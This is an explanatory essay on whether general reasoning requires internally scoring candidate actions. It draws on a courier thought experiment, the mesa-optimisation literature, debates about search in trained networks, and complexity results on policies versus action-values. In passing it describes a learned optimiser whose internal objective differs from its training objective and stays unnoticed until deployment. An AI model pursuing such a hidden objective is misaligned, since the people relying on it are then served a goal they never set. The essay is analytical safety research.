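# Does general reasoning require scoring candidate actions against an internal criterion?

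## What scoring candidate actions means

A system can choose what to do by generating several possible actions, rating each one, and taking the one with the best rating. Conventional chess programs work this way, and many people would describe their own deliberation similarly. Researchers in artificial intelligence, neuroscience and AI safety disagree about whether every system that reasons well about unfamiliar problems must do this. Some argue that without an internal standard for telling good options from bad ones, a system could only repeat what had worked before. Others argue that learned habits, direct calculation, feedback or prediction could produce broad competence without any comparison of options. The answer matters to safety researchers because a machine that rates its own options has an internal standard that may differ from the one its builders intended.

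A fair amount of the disagreement is about words. A small case with numbers helps to pin them down.

### Four couriers at a junction

A courier has a parcel for the hospital and stands at a junction where three roads lead off. Five routes reach the hospital.

| Road | First leg | Second leg | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 4 min to the bridge | 9 min by the quay, or 14 by the station | 13 or 18 min |
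| Middle | 6 min to the market | 5 min by the back lane, or 8 by the high street | 11 or 14 min |
| South | 3 min to the roundabout | 12 min by the ring road | 15 min |

Put four couriers there on four different days, and all four take the middle road.

Ann compares whole routes. She traces all five on the map in her head, gets times of 13, 18, 11, 14 and 15 minutes, and takes the first road of the 11-minute route.

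Ben has a card with one number for each road: north 13, middle 11, south 15. He takes the road with the lowest number without thinking about the market or the lane behind it.

Over hundreds of deliveries, Cora has learned to take the middle road to the hospital. She follows this rule without using a figure for either of the other two roads.

Dan works backward from the hospital. Its rear gate opens on the back lane, the lane starts at the market, and the middle road, where he is now, goes to the market.

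Ann and Ben score candidate actions. Each of them has a value for every road on one scale, minutes, and those values determine the choice. Cora and Dan don't score anything. Dan was a bit lucky, because if he had started from the quay instead of the lane, the same reasoning would have sent him north for a 13-minute trip. The planner in *A Proposal for Networks Capable of Continual Learning* (2025) works roughly as Dan does. It traces paths back from the goal until they reach the present situation, then picks at random among the usable first steps.

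Another way of working backward does involve scoring. A planner starts at the hospital and writes down the shortest time remaining from each place (market 5, bridge 9, roundabout 12). At the junction, the planner adds the time for the first leg to each figure and takes the smallest of the totals, 11, 13 and 15. This is called dynamic programming, and someone could have used it to fill in Ben's card. So working backward may or may not involve comparing options.

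The standard vocabulary applies fairly easily to the four couriers. A **policy** maps situations, and goals if there are any, to actions. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes it as a_t ~ π(· | h_t, g), where the policy π assigns a probability to each action given the task g and the history h_t of what the agent has observed and done. All four couriers have the same policy at this junction, but the word "policy" doesn't specify how an action is produced.

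The numbers on Ben's card are **action-values**, estimates of how well things will turn out if he takes a given road now. The north road's action-value is 4 + min(9, 14) = 13. The slow way past the station doesn't count towards it because this kind of action-value is calculated on the assumption that Ben chooses sensibly afterwards.

Ann's map is a **world model**, meaning information that lets one predict what follows from each action in each state. Zhu warns that people use the term for everything from video generators to learned simulators, so it needs a definition each time. Ben doesn't need a map at the junction, though whoever wrote the card probably had one.

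**Look-ahead** means using a representation of future states or moves to choose the present action. Ann and Dan both look ahead, though Dan never compares roads. **Search** means generating and scoring candidates while the system runs, as Ann does. Ben scores candidates without searching, though he could also be described as searching a list of three.

Ben and Cora both rely on **amortisation**, which means doing the heavy computation during training so that the finished system can answer directly. Ben keeps the scores, while Cora keeps only the answers. *Chapter 10. Policy Gradient Methods*, from a reinforcement learning textbook, makes the same distinction. Action-value methods learn what each action is worth and choose by those estimates, while a parameterised policy can select actions without consulting any values, even if values helped in learning it. Similarly, Cora may have learned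 her answers from a notebook of delivery times that she kept for a year and then threw out.

One reason to choose actions without scoring them is that a rule for choosing is sometimes much simpler than a formula for the scores. *Policy Search*, a set of lecture slides (Parr, 2024), gives the example of balancing a hinged pole. A rule hardly longer than "when the pole's angle and angular velocity have the same sign, push the opposite way" is close to optimal, while a good formula for the value of each position is hard to find.

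If the back lane is closed, Ann strikes out the 11-minute route, sees that 13 minutes is the best remaining time, and goes north. Ben and Cora go middle as usual, find the lane shut, and arrive by the high street after 14 minutes. But if Cora had a longer rule ("middle, unless the lane is shut, then north"), she would match Ann exactly, so adapting to change does not prove that someone is scoring routes.

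### What "general reasoning" covers

General reasoning here means performing well on unfamiliar problems in many domains, with goals that someone can set while the system is running. A rule for one hospital doesn't meet this definition. The courier has to handle an address she learns at the junction, in a city she may not know, and next week she might have to make a seating plan.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) makes the part about goals precise. It defines an agent as a policy that takes a goal as input and does nearly as well as possible on every goal in a large family, including sequences of sub-goals and either-or combinations. The agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. With δ = 0.1, if the best possible courier would succeed 90% of the time, this one must succeed at least 81% of the time. This definition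 covers a single environment, while Zhu's generalist agent must also work across a range of environments, some of them new to it.

Neither definition mentions scoring, nor should it, because including the comparison of options in the meaning of "reasoning" would answer the question by stipulation. Generality comes in degrees, so a system can be a partial counterexample.

### Optimisers, selection and control

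AI safety work usually starts from the definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper calls a system an optimiser if it internally searches a space of possible outputs, plans or strategies for elements that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Whether a system qualifies therefore depends on the algorithm it runs. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it isn't an optimiser under this definition because its designer did the searching and the cap itself runs no algorithm.

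Training is itself an optimiser, since it searches for network settings that do well on some measure. If the resulting network also searches, Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimiser (a learned optimiser) and its internal criterion the mesa-objective. That criterion may differ from the measure used in training. Suppose a firm trains couriers to earn tips, but Ann learns to minimise delivery time. Fast couriers earn good tips, so for months nobody can tell the difference. It shows when a customer wants a wedding cake driven slowly and Ann rushes it.

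They also distinguish the mesa-objective from the behavioural objective, which an observer would infer from the system's behaviour. Every system has a behavioural objective of some sort, even if, like the bottle cap's, it is only to behave as the system does. Judged by behaviour, Cora minimises minutes just as Ann does. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) makes a similar objection to behavioural definitions of having a goal, because a good fit shows only that a formal model describes the system well, not that the goal is in the system. Testing for scoring therefore requires examining the system's internal workings.

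Ben is a borderline optimiser on this definition. His card rates three roads, but he has no standard for rating a fourth road that opened last week. The definition also has a larger gap, which Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. They worry about systems that push coherently towards an unsafe objective, and they assume that search is enough to produce such coherence, though they say it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for it.

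Abram Demski thought the definition left out something important. *Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) splits optimisation into two clusters. His example of selection is simulated annealing, an algorithm that tries and scores possible answers one after another and returns only the final one. It can try any option at any time, and a bad try wastes only the effort of evaluating it. His example of control is a heat-seeking missile. It has only one flight, and each correction affects both the outcome and what later corrections can achieve.

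Other cases fall in between. A thermostat controls a room's temperature by correcting deviations. A plant does something like this on a much larger scale, with no target written down anywhere obvious. A guided missile may track its target with a simple world model and calculate its steering from a formula, in which case it has a model and an objective but does no search. A chess program is a controller with selection inside, because it examines many moves before it plays one. Ann resembles the chess program because she can imagine driving all five routes before she drives one.

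Demski never claimed that the boundary between selection and control was sharp. He tried defining selection as optimisation in which only the end result matters, then noticed that this excludes natural selection, which is surely a case of selection. He came to suspect that the terms may distinguish ways of analysing a system more than they distinguish kinds of system. People still find the distinction useful. For example, Ngo (2026) guesses in *On Goal-Models* that the outermost loop of human behaviour may be a control process.

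Selection counts as scoring only if it happens inside the system, at the moment of choice. Training also selects, by trying many settings and keeping the better ones, so every trained network is a product of selection whether or not it scores candidate actions.

### Two senses of "search"

The word "search" causes confusion in this debate because it has a narrow and a wide sense. In the narrow sense, a search evaluates candidates and returns the best one. The wide sense comes from *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022), which defines general-purpose search as a process that takes a problem or goal from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it or scores well on it. The score in this definition is an outsider's measure of the plan, and the definition doesn't restrict how the process produces the plan.

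He defines scoring broadly because people plan by working with constraints and seldom list complete plans. A courier, for example, might realize that the van is too tall for the bridge on the north road and rule out both routes along that road before timing either.

Two people using different senses of "search" can both be right and still seem to disagree. One says that any general reasoner must search, in the wide sense, which is close to true by definition because a general reasoner takes in problems and returns solutions. The other, thinking of the narrow sense, objects that Gaussian elimination solves systems of linear equations by a fixed procedure, without trying out candidate answers. The claim is only interesting in the narrow sense, so "search" has that meaning from here on unless otherwise noted.

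Even the narrow sense is imprecise. In *Searching for Search*, NicholasKees and janus (2022) set out to look for search inside language models and concluded that "we don't even know what 'search' is". They do offer a useful measure, which is that narrowing 2^N possibilities to one takes N bits of optimisation, and we can ask where those bits came from. Every courier needs log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits to pick one of three roads. Ann gets them by comparing routes on the spot, while Cora got them from years of deliveries.

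They also warn that the candidates inside a network may not look like solutions. A chess player might run through threats instead of moves, and an investigator looking only for moves would miss the search. Hudson (2024), in *Searching for Searching for Search*, calls looking for search conceptually fraught and possibly not worth pursuing. That seems too pessimistic about the easy cases, but it is a reason to test for something more specific than "search".

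### A working test

Three conditions separate Ann and Ben from Cora and Dan:

1. The system represents several candidate actions before it commits to one.
2. It rates each of them by a common criterion.
3. The ratings cause the choice.

Cora fails at the start, since only one road ever comes up. The backward planner that picks at random has several candidates and fails on the rating. (One could call "leads to the goal" a pass-or-fail rating. But steps that lead elsewhere never arise in the first place, so no rating rejects them.)

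The causal condition rules out a subtler case. A courier might correctly work out the time for every road, then take the middle one because he always does. His ratings are accurate but don't affect his choice. We couldn't discover this by watching him, or even by reading his mind and finding the correct numbers there. We would have to change a number and see whether his choice changed. If we change the entry for the middle road on Ben's card from 11 to 17, Ben goes north, but if we change the same figure in the other courier's head, he still takes the middle road.

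The closest published precedent is *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025), which studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The paper counts an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. To test that influence, the researchers alter the plans inside the network and check whether its behaviour follows. Unlike the three-part test, this standard requires the agent to predict consequences, so Ben with his card would fail it. It does not require rival plans, as the three-part test does.

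An agent can score candidate actions one at a time. For example, a courier with a 12-minute deadline might consider the north road, reject it because it takes 13 minutes, and then consider the middle road. The courier has rated both roads by the same standard.

Some engineered systems clearly score candidate actions. The planner in *Second Thoughts* (2026) runs each of 256 candidate action sequences, all eight steps long, through a learned world model four times. It refines the candidates over four rounds, using the 32 that score highest. It then uses new runs to score the best sequence again, against the action proposed by a fast learned policy. If every round draws a full 256 candidates, the planner simulates about 4,000 futures for one decision, even when the agent rejects the plan.

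### Why output probabilities do not pass by themselves

Any policy can be written as a probability for each action, so having such probabilities can't be enough to count as scoring. Suppose a neural network at the junction outputs north 0.15, middle 0.80, south 0.05. It gives each of the three candidates a number, and the numbers determine what happens. But Cora's rule can also be written this way, as the list 0, 1, 0, and a thermostat assigns probability 1 to "heat" on a cold morning. If these numbers counted as scores, the claim that general reasoners score their options would be true of everything that acts.

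The probabilities measure how likely each action is, which can differ greatly from how good it is, so they lack a criterion. In behaviour cloning, a common training method that Zhu describes, a network learns to give high probability to whatever the demonstrators did. If most couriers take the middle road because there is a good café on it, the network outputs 0.80 for that road regardless of how many minutes the trip takes.

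Training on reward does not automatically close the gap. Networks of this kind usually compute an unbounded number for each action, often called a preference, and convert the preferences to probabilities by taking exponentials and dividing by their sum. If training keeps rewarding the middle road for being quicker, its preference can keep rising relative to the others as the policy approaches certainty, even though the true difference between the middle and north roads stays at two minutes. Unlike an action-value estimate, which can be right or wrong about the number of minutes, a preference only has to be larger than the others to make its action the most likely.

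A defender of scoring could reply that the last step of such a network does compare three numbers on a common scale. It does, and the line drawn here is partly a convention, but it is useful because it leaves open whether something earlier in the network rated the roads and so produced the 0.80. The output can't settle that, because a network that passes the test by computing action-values and picking the highest may output the same probabilities as one that fails because it has memorised "hospital, middle".

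### Three readings of "requires"

With a test in hand, the claim that general reasoning *requires* scoring can still mean three different things.

It can mean that scoring is **logically necessary**, so that no possible system could reason generally without it. A single counterexample refutes this, even if it is impractical. For a city with 1,000 junctions, a table listing the best first road for every pair of start and destination would have about a million entries. If any of 50 streets can be open or closed, the table grows by a factor of 2^50, to around 10^21 entries. A courier with that table would handle every closure as well as Ann without comparing anything. Richens and colleagues prove a related necessity result, that in a broad class of environments, any agent that does well enough on sufficiently varied goals has a policy that determines an approximate world model, whatever its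 architecture. But a world model is information about consequences, and an agent could have one without ever rating an option.

Or it can mean that scoring is **necessary under limits of memory and time**. No courier can carry 10^21 entries, but a short procedure that compares routes would replace them all. This is the basis for the argument that search is the most compact way to store a good policy. Limits on time, however, can rule out search. NicholasKees and janus point out that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, has a fixed number of layers, which caps the steps it can take in sequence for each prediction. Some searches need more steps than that.

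The remaining reading concerns **what training tends to produce**. Training might usually arrive at scoring even if scoring is dispensable in principle and in practice, or rarely find it even if it is the best design available. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has stated as a general principle that we should expect AI systems to have the cognitive patterns that lead to the behaviour training selects for. Ann and Cora behave alike at the junction, so that principle can't be used to predict which of them training would produce. The outcome depends on which is easier for training to reach from a random starting point, and on how often the lane is closed. Hubinger and colleagues made this one of their two main questions in 2019, and described the conditions under which training finds optimisers as very poorly understood.

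## Is search the most compact way to store a good policy?

Hubinger and colleagues give the main argument that training will produce search. Some tasks need a very complex policy, but a procedure that searches for good actions can be short even when the policy it replaces would be enormous. Training methods tend towards simple solutions, so, other things being equal, training should favour the search procedure.

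Their example is a maze. Suppose the way out passes 10,000 forks, each offering left or right. Storing the policy as a list of turns takes 10,000 bits, a little over a kilobyte. A program that reads the map of any maze and finds a path through it might take a few hundred bytes. If the pressure towards short descriptions is strong enough, a system trained only on this maze could end up able to solve any maze.

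Search saves the most space when the details vary a lot but the overall structure stays the same. Chess has a vast number of positions, but the same strategy of searching the tree of possible moves, guided by rules of thumb, works in all of them. Search would save nothing for a classifier that has to learn random noise, because noise has no structure to exploit. Search isn't worth having for tic-tac-toe either, because a few simple rules are enough to play it perfectly.

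The weak step is to infer that search is the shortest way to store a good policy because it is a short one. Someone who keeps a hand on the left-hand wall will get out of any maze whose walls all connect to the outer boundary. That rule is shorter than a path-finding program and doesn't compare possible routes. But it doesn't necessarily find the quickest way out, so which program is shortest depends on how good the answer has to be.

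Hubinger and colleagues have a companion argument about variety, with a small model behind it. They measure optimisation in bits, and training has P bits to spend. It can tune the policy directly, or it can build a learned algorithm that contributes x bits of its own every time it runs, at a training cost of f(x). If the environment contains N situations and each needs a completely different policy, the situations have to share the tuning, but each gets the full benefit of the search. The total for each situation is

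(P − f(x)) / N + x

and the model assumes that training picks the x that makes this largest. Take P = 1,000 and let each bit of search cost 20 bits of training (both figures are invented). With 10 situations, pure tuning gives each one 100 bits, while putting everything into search gives 50. With 100 situations, tuning gives each one only 10 bits and search still gives 50. The balance tips at N = 20.

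Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and its conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that the policies are completely different. Real situations overlap. A courier's habit of getting onto the ring road first might work for thousands of trips, and those trips could then share the same tuning.

They also gave reasons why training might not produce search. Training usually improves a system in small steps, and half a search algorithm may be useless, so there may be no gradual path to a whole one. They thought training was more likely to produce a network of well-tuned heuristics in models that took far more compute to train than to run, as many did in 2019. They expected any penalty on running time to make search less likely. And they conjectured that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit for a problem can be a learned optimiser.

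### The reply from fixed compute

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, a forum post from August 2022, focuses on running time. It was partly a reply to John Wentworth (johnswentworth), who had gone further than Hubinger and colleagues. He thought we could probably rule out a loose collection of situation-specific habits, because it would be much less compact than a search with a simple objective.

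Compactness here usually means Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that does the job, regardless of how long it takes to run. The post's extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list until it is in order. It may be the shortest sorting program, but it needs about 8 × 10^67 shuffles on average to sort a pack of 52 cards. Human programmers like short programs because their own time costs more than the machine's. According to the post, this habit has misled people about what training selects for.

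Gradient descent, the standard training method for neural networks, adjusts a network's numerical weights a little at a time without changing the size of the computation. The post imagines a budget of 50 serial steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Within such a budget, a search algorithm's shortness is no advantage, and searching uses computation that could have gone to a better direct policy. Suppose that imagining and rating one route takes a tenth of the budget. A network that searches can then compare ten rough ratings, while a direct one can use the whole budget to produce a single answer.

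The argument has three exceptions. It does not cover control, so training might still produce something like a sophisticated thermostat, which has an internal target but does not compare options. It is weaker in domains such as randomised mazes, where a direct policy has few regularities to exploit. It also may not apply to evolution, which favours short descriptions because a genome is far too small to specify each connection in a brain. Hubinger and colleagues had already made the same point about DNA and noted that deep learning does not have this limit, because it sets each weight directly.

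The comments under the post contain better objections than the author anticipated. One reader suggested that search need not be all or nothing, since a network could learn many heuristics and use them to run a small, efficient search. The author agreed that search is a matter of degree, but would not call a network very search-like if it took five steps of improvement from an excellent starting point, because most of the work went into finding that starting point. That seems a fair description of where the work happens, but it is a larger concession than it appears, because the network would still use an internal criterion to guide those five steps.

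Wentworth objected that good search algorithms rarely work through candidates one by one. They store the results of sub-searches, or solve an easier version of a problem to guide the search on the hard one, and these tricks work in a wide range of domains. So search needn't be as inefficient as the post assumes. The author replied that human problem-solvers, who may evaluate only a few dozen possibilities directly, aren't doing much search in the narrow sense. By then they were mostly disagreeing about what "search" means.

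Another commenter defended the link between training and short descriptions. They argued that many different settings of the weights produce the same simple behaviour, so simple behaviours fill more of the space of possible networks, and a process that starts at a random point is more likely to find them. The author replied that simple behaviours can each take up more room without taking up more room overall, and gave a counterexample in which the whole model is a square matrix (a grid of numbers). Non-invertible matrices, which lose information about their input, are in a sense simpler, and each such behaviour may take up more room than any one invertible behaviour. Yet a random matrix is almost certain to be invertible, because there are so many more invertible matrices. According to the author, gradient descent favours weights or functions with a small norm (a measure of overall size),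 and a billion small weights can have a very long description.

The strongest objection came from a commenter who asked what an algorithm as capable as a human would look like if it didn't search. The author hypothesized that humans owe their success more to language and imitation than to individual thinking, and briefly mentioned hierarchical control. As a working example, the author suggested AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft at a very high level and probably doesn't weigh many possibilities before it acts. The commenter agreed that culture is important but didn't see how inherited habits could have produced the steam engine, and nobody in the exchange described an algorithm that matches humans without searching.

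### The vocabulary of complexity theory

Neither side proved its claim about what training favors. Complexity theory can't settle that either, but it has exact results on how large a policy has to be, how hard it is to compute, and how both compare with the difficulty of computing values.

The results concern Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward for each state or action. The rule and the rewards together make up the model, which is what an accurate world model represents. The theorems measure how hard a model, policy or action-value is to compute by the circuit it requires. A circuit is a network of simple logical gates. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output.

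A quantity is polynomial in n if it grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. For n = 100, n³ is a million, while 2^n is about 10^30.

| Class | What belongs to it |
|---|---|
| AC⁰ | Problems for circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size, with AND, OR and NOT gates |
| TC⁰ | The same, with added gates that report whether most of their inputs are 1 |
| L | Problems that a program can solve with a logarithmic amount of memory |
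| P | Problems that a program can solve in polynomial time |
| NP | Problems where a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time |
| P/poly | Problems that have polynomial-size circuits, one per input length, however hard those circuits are to find |

AND and OR gates in the top two classes can take any number of inputs. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it, which makes it one of the hardest problems in the class. Each of the first five classes contains the ones above it. Mathematicians have proved that TC⁰ is larger than AC⁰, but no one has proved that TC⁰ differs even from NP, though nearly everyone in the field believes it does.

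### Short environments without short policies

*On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (Liberatore, 2004) presents an environment that has a short description but whose optimal policy almost certainly does not. The environment amounts to a betting game about logical formulas. Each formula is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", and it is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. Deciding whether such a formula is satisfiable is an NP-complete problem called 3-SAT.

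In the game, random draws produce a formula with n variables, and the agent bets on whether it is satisfiable. Coin tosses then set each variable to true or false. A bet on "unsatisfiable" always pays 2. A bet on "satisfiable" pays 2^(n+1) if the assignment makes the formula true, and 1 if it doesn't.

With three variables, there are eight assignments and the big prize is 16. If exactly one assignment works, betting on "satisfiable" pays 7/8 × 1 + 1/8 × 16 = 2.875 on average, more than the alternative's 2. If none works, it pays 1. So the best policy bets on "satisfiable" exactly when the formula is satisfiable, which means it can be used to solve 3-SAT.

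Liberatore's theorem allows unlimited time to study the game in advance and write notes. The notes may contain anything, as long as they have polynomial size and lead to the right bet in polynomial time. If such notes always existed, NP would be contained in P/poly, which would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of increasingly hard classes built on top of NP, to its second level. Complexity theorists think such a collapse is very unlikely, but nobody has ruled it out, so the result is conditional.

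This is a stronger claim than saying that the policy is hard to find, since a hard question can have a short answer. For example, the answer to whether a given program halts is a single bit, even though no general method can work it out. The setup is also a close model of amortisation, with the preparation corresponding to training and the notes to the finished network. In the worst case, then, no amount of training can fit optimal play into a system of reasonable size that answers in reasonable time.

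A very short search program can play the game by trying all 2^n assignments and betting on "satisfiable" if one of them works. It is far more compact in Kolmogorov's sense than a table of bets, as Hubinger and colleagues would expect. But with 100 variables it has about 10^30 assignments to try, so a system with limited compute can't run it. The defenders of compactness are right that the program is short, but length is the wrong thing to measure, which is the point of the fixed-compute reply. A short program also doesn't have to be a search. A prover that derives consequences from the clauses until it reaches a contradiction can be short too, though it can also take exponentially long.

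*Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Feng and Zhong, 2023) uses a similar game to compare the policy with the model. The agent sees a formula and can either give up at once for a reward of 0.5 or set the variables one at a time and earn 1 if the finished assignment makes the formula true. Suppose there are two variables and two clauses, and a clause may repeat a variable. If the formula is "(u₁ or u₁ or u₂) and (not u₁ or not u₁ or not u₂)", the agent should play on, since making u₁ true and u₂ false earns 1. If the formula is "(u₁ or u₁ or u₁) and (not u₁ or not u₁ or not u₁)", no assignment makes it true, so the agent should take the 0.5.

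The model of this game is in AC⁰, because changing one variable and checking a finished assignment are both easy. Finding the optimal first move and computing its action-value are both NP-complete. This seems to favor a world model plus search, at least in theory, because the rules are tiny and all the difficulty lies in working out what follows from them.

### When scoring is harder than acting

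In other environments, the policy is easy to represent but the action-values are hard to represent. The simplest example is in *On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023). The state is a row of n bits, each action flips two of them, and the agent gets a reward when all the bits are 0.

With four bits, for example, the agent can get from 1010 to 0000 by flipping the first and third. It can never get there from 1110, because flipping a pair always leaves an odd number of 1s odd. So knowing whether a state is worth anything requires knowing whether its number of 1s is even. This is the parity function, which a theorem from the 1980s shows AC⁰ circuits can't compute, even though they can compute the model.

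Zhu and colleagues don't discuss policies, but a simple optimal one is to flip the two leftmost 1s and, once all the bits are 0, pick the same bit twice so that nothing changes. When only one 1 remains, every action is equally useless. A fixed-depth circuit can find the two leftmost 1s, so an agent following this policy acts optimally without being able to tell whether it will succeed.

They extend the gap between model and action-value to a much larger family, in which a control sequence moves across the bits and the agent decides at each position whether to flip. But parity is only slightly too hard for AC⁰, and a circuit with majority gates can compute it. Feng and Zhong point out that ordinary neural networks of fixed depth can compute majority too, so a gap this narrow needn't limit them.

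They widen it with a game about circuits. The state shows a circuit and the node values known so far, with none known at the start. Each action picks a node and reveals its value if the node's inputs are known. The agent earns 1 if the last node's value is 1. Here are two five-node circuits that differ only in node 4.

| Node | Circuit A | Value | Circuit B | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | constant 1 | 1 | constant 1 | 1 |
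| 2 | constant 0 | 0 | constant 0 | 0 |
| 3 | node 1 OR node 2 | 1 | node 1 OR node 2 | 1 |
| 4 | NOT node 2 | 1 | NOT node 1 | 0 |
| 5 | node 3 AND node 4 | 1 | node 3 AND node 4 | 0 |

The optimal policy is to pick the lowest-numbered node that is ready and still unknown. In both circuits, that means picking nodes 1 to 5 in order. The action-value of the first move is 1 in circuit A and 0 in circuit B, and the only known general way to find it is to work through the circuit. Feng and Zhong prove that the policy is in AC⁰, while computing the action-value is P-complete. P-complete problems are the ones in P that researchers least expect parallel computation to speed up much.

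Liberatore's paper gives an even starker example, though for another purpose. A policy takes n actions in a fixed order, and each action sets one variable of a formula by coin toss. The reward is 1 if the resulting formula is true. The expected reward is therefore the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2^n, so for "x₁ or x₂" it is 3/4. The policy is easy to follow, but deciding whether its expected reward exceeds a given number is complete for PP, a class that includes problems such as deciding whether at least half of all assignments satisfy a formula.

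Feng and Zhong show that if the number of actions is polynomial, anyone with the optimal action-values can get the optimal policy with little extra computation, by choosing the action with the highest value. A compact table of values therefore always yields a compact policy, but a compact policy may have no corresponding compact table of values. For the couriers, this means that the compactness argument can support Ann, who has a map and compares routes on the spot, but not Ben, who has a card of stored values.

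These theorems, however, are about action-values, which measure how good each option is. To choose well, an agent only needs to know which option is best. In the circuit game, the hard part is computing how good that option is. Other criteria are easier to compute. The node numbers in the circuit game could even be called scores, since the agent picks the lowest number among several ready nodes. Any easy policy can also be turned into an easy score by giving 1 to the action it picks and 0 to the rest, though that criterion is as trivial as the bottle cap's objective of behaving like a bottle cap. So the results refute the idea that acting well requires knowing how well things will turn out, but they don't rule out a system that ranks its options by some rougher standard.

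### One pass through a transformer, and many

Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that a transformer, with its fixed number of layers, can compute only functions in TC⁰ in a single pass if the precision of its internal numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends this limit to precision far beyond what is practical, so rounding does not cause the limit.

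The cause is parallelism. Designers built transformers to do as much as possible at once, which makes training them at a huge scale affordable, but a computation with few serial steps can't follow a long chain of dependencies. Merrill and Sabharwal expect similar limits for any architecture that scales this way.

Feng and Zhong extend their results to transformers with a fixed number of layers and polynomial width. Such a transformer can compute the optimal policy for the circuit game, but if TC⁰ is smaller than P, none can compute the game's action-values for circuits of every size. If TC⁰ is smaller than NP, none can compute the optimal first move in the formula game. So if both assumptions hold, a single pass is enough to act perfectly in the circuit game but not to score its actions accurately, and in the formula game it is not enough for either.

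A transformer can get past this limit by writing intermediate steps, as the circuit game shows. On each pass, it reads what it has written so far, finds the lowest-numbered ready node, computes that node's value and writes it down. According to Feng and Zhong's results, a fixed number of layers is enough both to pick the node and to update its value. Repeating the passes supplies the depth that the network lacks, so after n passes the system has written down the last node's value and solved a P-complete problem that a single pass can't solve if TC⁰ is smaller than P.

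Written steps still don't give optimal play in the formula game unless P equals NP, because polynomially many passes, each taking polynomial time, take polynomial time in total.

This weakens the fixed-compute reply. Its limit of 50 serial steps applies to one pass, and a model that writes a chain of thought can run more passes on a harder problem. Hubinger and colleagues made the general point in 2019, writing that the ability to save and recall information favours learned search because it loosens the limit on computing time. But the extra time is just as useful for computations other than search. The loop that evaluates the circuit is long, serial and correct, yet it never estimates how well any option will turn out. The reply's point about description length also still holds, because longer outputs don't bias gradient descent toward short programs.

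### Hard cases and ordinary ones

Most of these theorems are about exact answers on every possible input as n grows, but competence usually requires less. Richens and colleagues' general agent, for example, only has to come close to the best achievable success rate.

In Liberatore's game, the optimal policy very probably has no compact form, but a very short policy is nearly optimal. For n variables, the random draws produce (2n)³ clauses, which makes 216 clauses when n = 3. A given assignment makes a random clause true with probability 7/8, so it satisfies all 216 with probability (7/8)^216, or about 3 × 10^−13. There are only eight assignments, so the chance that the formula is satisfiable is below three in a trillion, and it shrinks further as n grows. An agent that always bets on "unsatisfiable", without reading the formula, therefore makes the optimal bet in practically every round and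 loses almost no expected reward.

Hard cases still exist, and the lazy bet could fail badly if the formulas came from an opponent trying to win or from a code designed to resist breaking. The theorems also imply little about any one fixed size. For circuits of up to 50 nodes, some transformer with enough layers computes every action-value exactly. The limit applies only to a network that must handle ever larger circuits.

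The evidence for ordinary environments is experimental and limited. Feng and Zhong trained agents to control four simulated bodies, including a humanoid and an ant. They then trained separate networks of various sizes to predict the next state, the reward, the agent's action and the action-value. In every setting, the networks made the largest relative errors on action-values, smaller ones on actions, and the smallest on next states and rewards. Zhu and colleagues also found larger errors on action-values than on next states and rewards in five environments of this kind, but they didn't test policies.

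The order matches the theory, but neither team had the true optimal values. Zhu and colleagues used values that a trained agent had learned, so some of the difficulty may come from fitting that agent's mistakes. Simulated walking is also a narrow sample, and very different from reasoning about unfamiliar problems. The experiments are evidence against the idea that storing a value for every action is the compact option. They don't compare a direct policy with a network that stores a model and searches it under the same computing budget, and that comparison is needed to settle the dispute over compactness.

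## Does flexible behaviour imply an evaluating structure inside?

One line of argument infers a system's inner workings from what it can do. It is older than the arguments about size, which start from what a system has to store. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence research, proposed the heuristic search hypothesis, according to which a system that works with symbols solves problems by search. It generates possible solutions and modifies them step by step until one meets the conditions of the problem, using rules of thumb, or heuristics, to avoid trying everything.

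Newell and Simon presented the hypothesis as an empirical generalisation from two decades of work on programs and human problem solvers. They also denied that more search means more intelligence. A system that knows enough about a problem can solve it without searching, and it searches when its knowledge runs out. So the hypothesis applies most strongly to unfamiliar problems.

According to the argument from novelty, a system that reliably solves new problems must rate possible answers by an internal criterion. Nobody can have stored the answer to a problem that nobody has met, so the system must produce it on the spot. There are many possible answers, and without a standard for telling good ones from bad ones, the system could find a good one only by luck.

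Flexible behaviour doesn't imply an evaluating structure, as column addition shows. There are about 10^40 pairs of 20-digit numbers, and almost none of them has ever come up. A child who knows how to carry can add any pair correctly without considering a second answer, so a stored rule can cover cases that nobody has met. A defender could reply that addition is one domain, and that a general reasoner first has to work out which method to use. That's fair, and comparing options does look helpful for choosing a method, but the original claim was that comparing them is unavoidable, and this reply doesn't show that.

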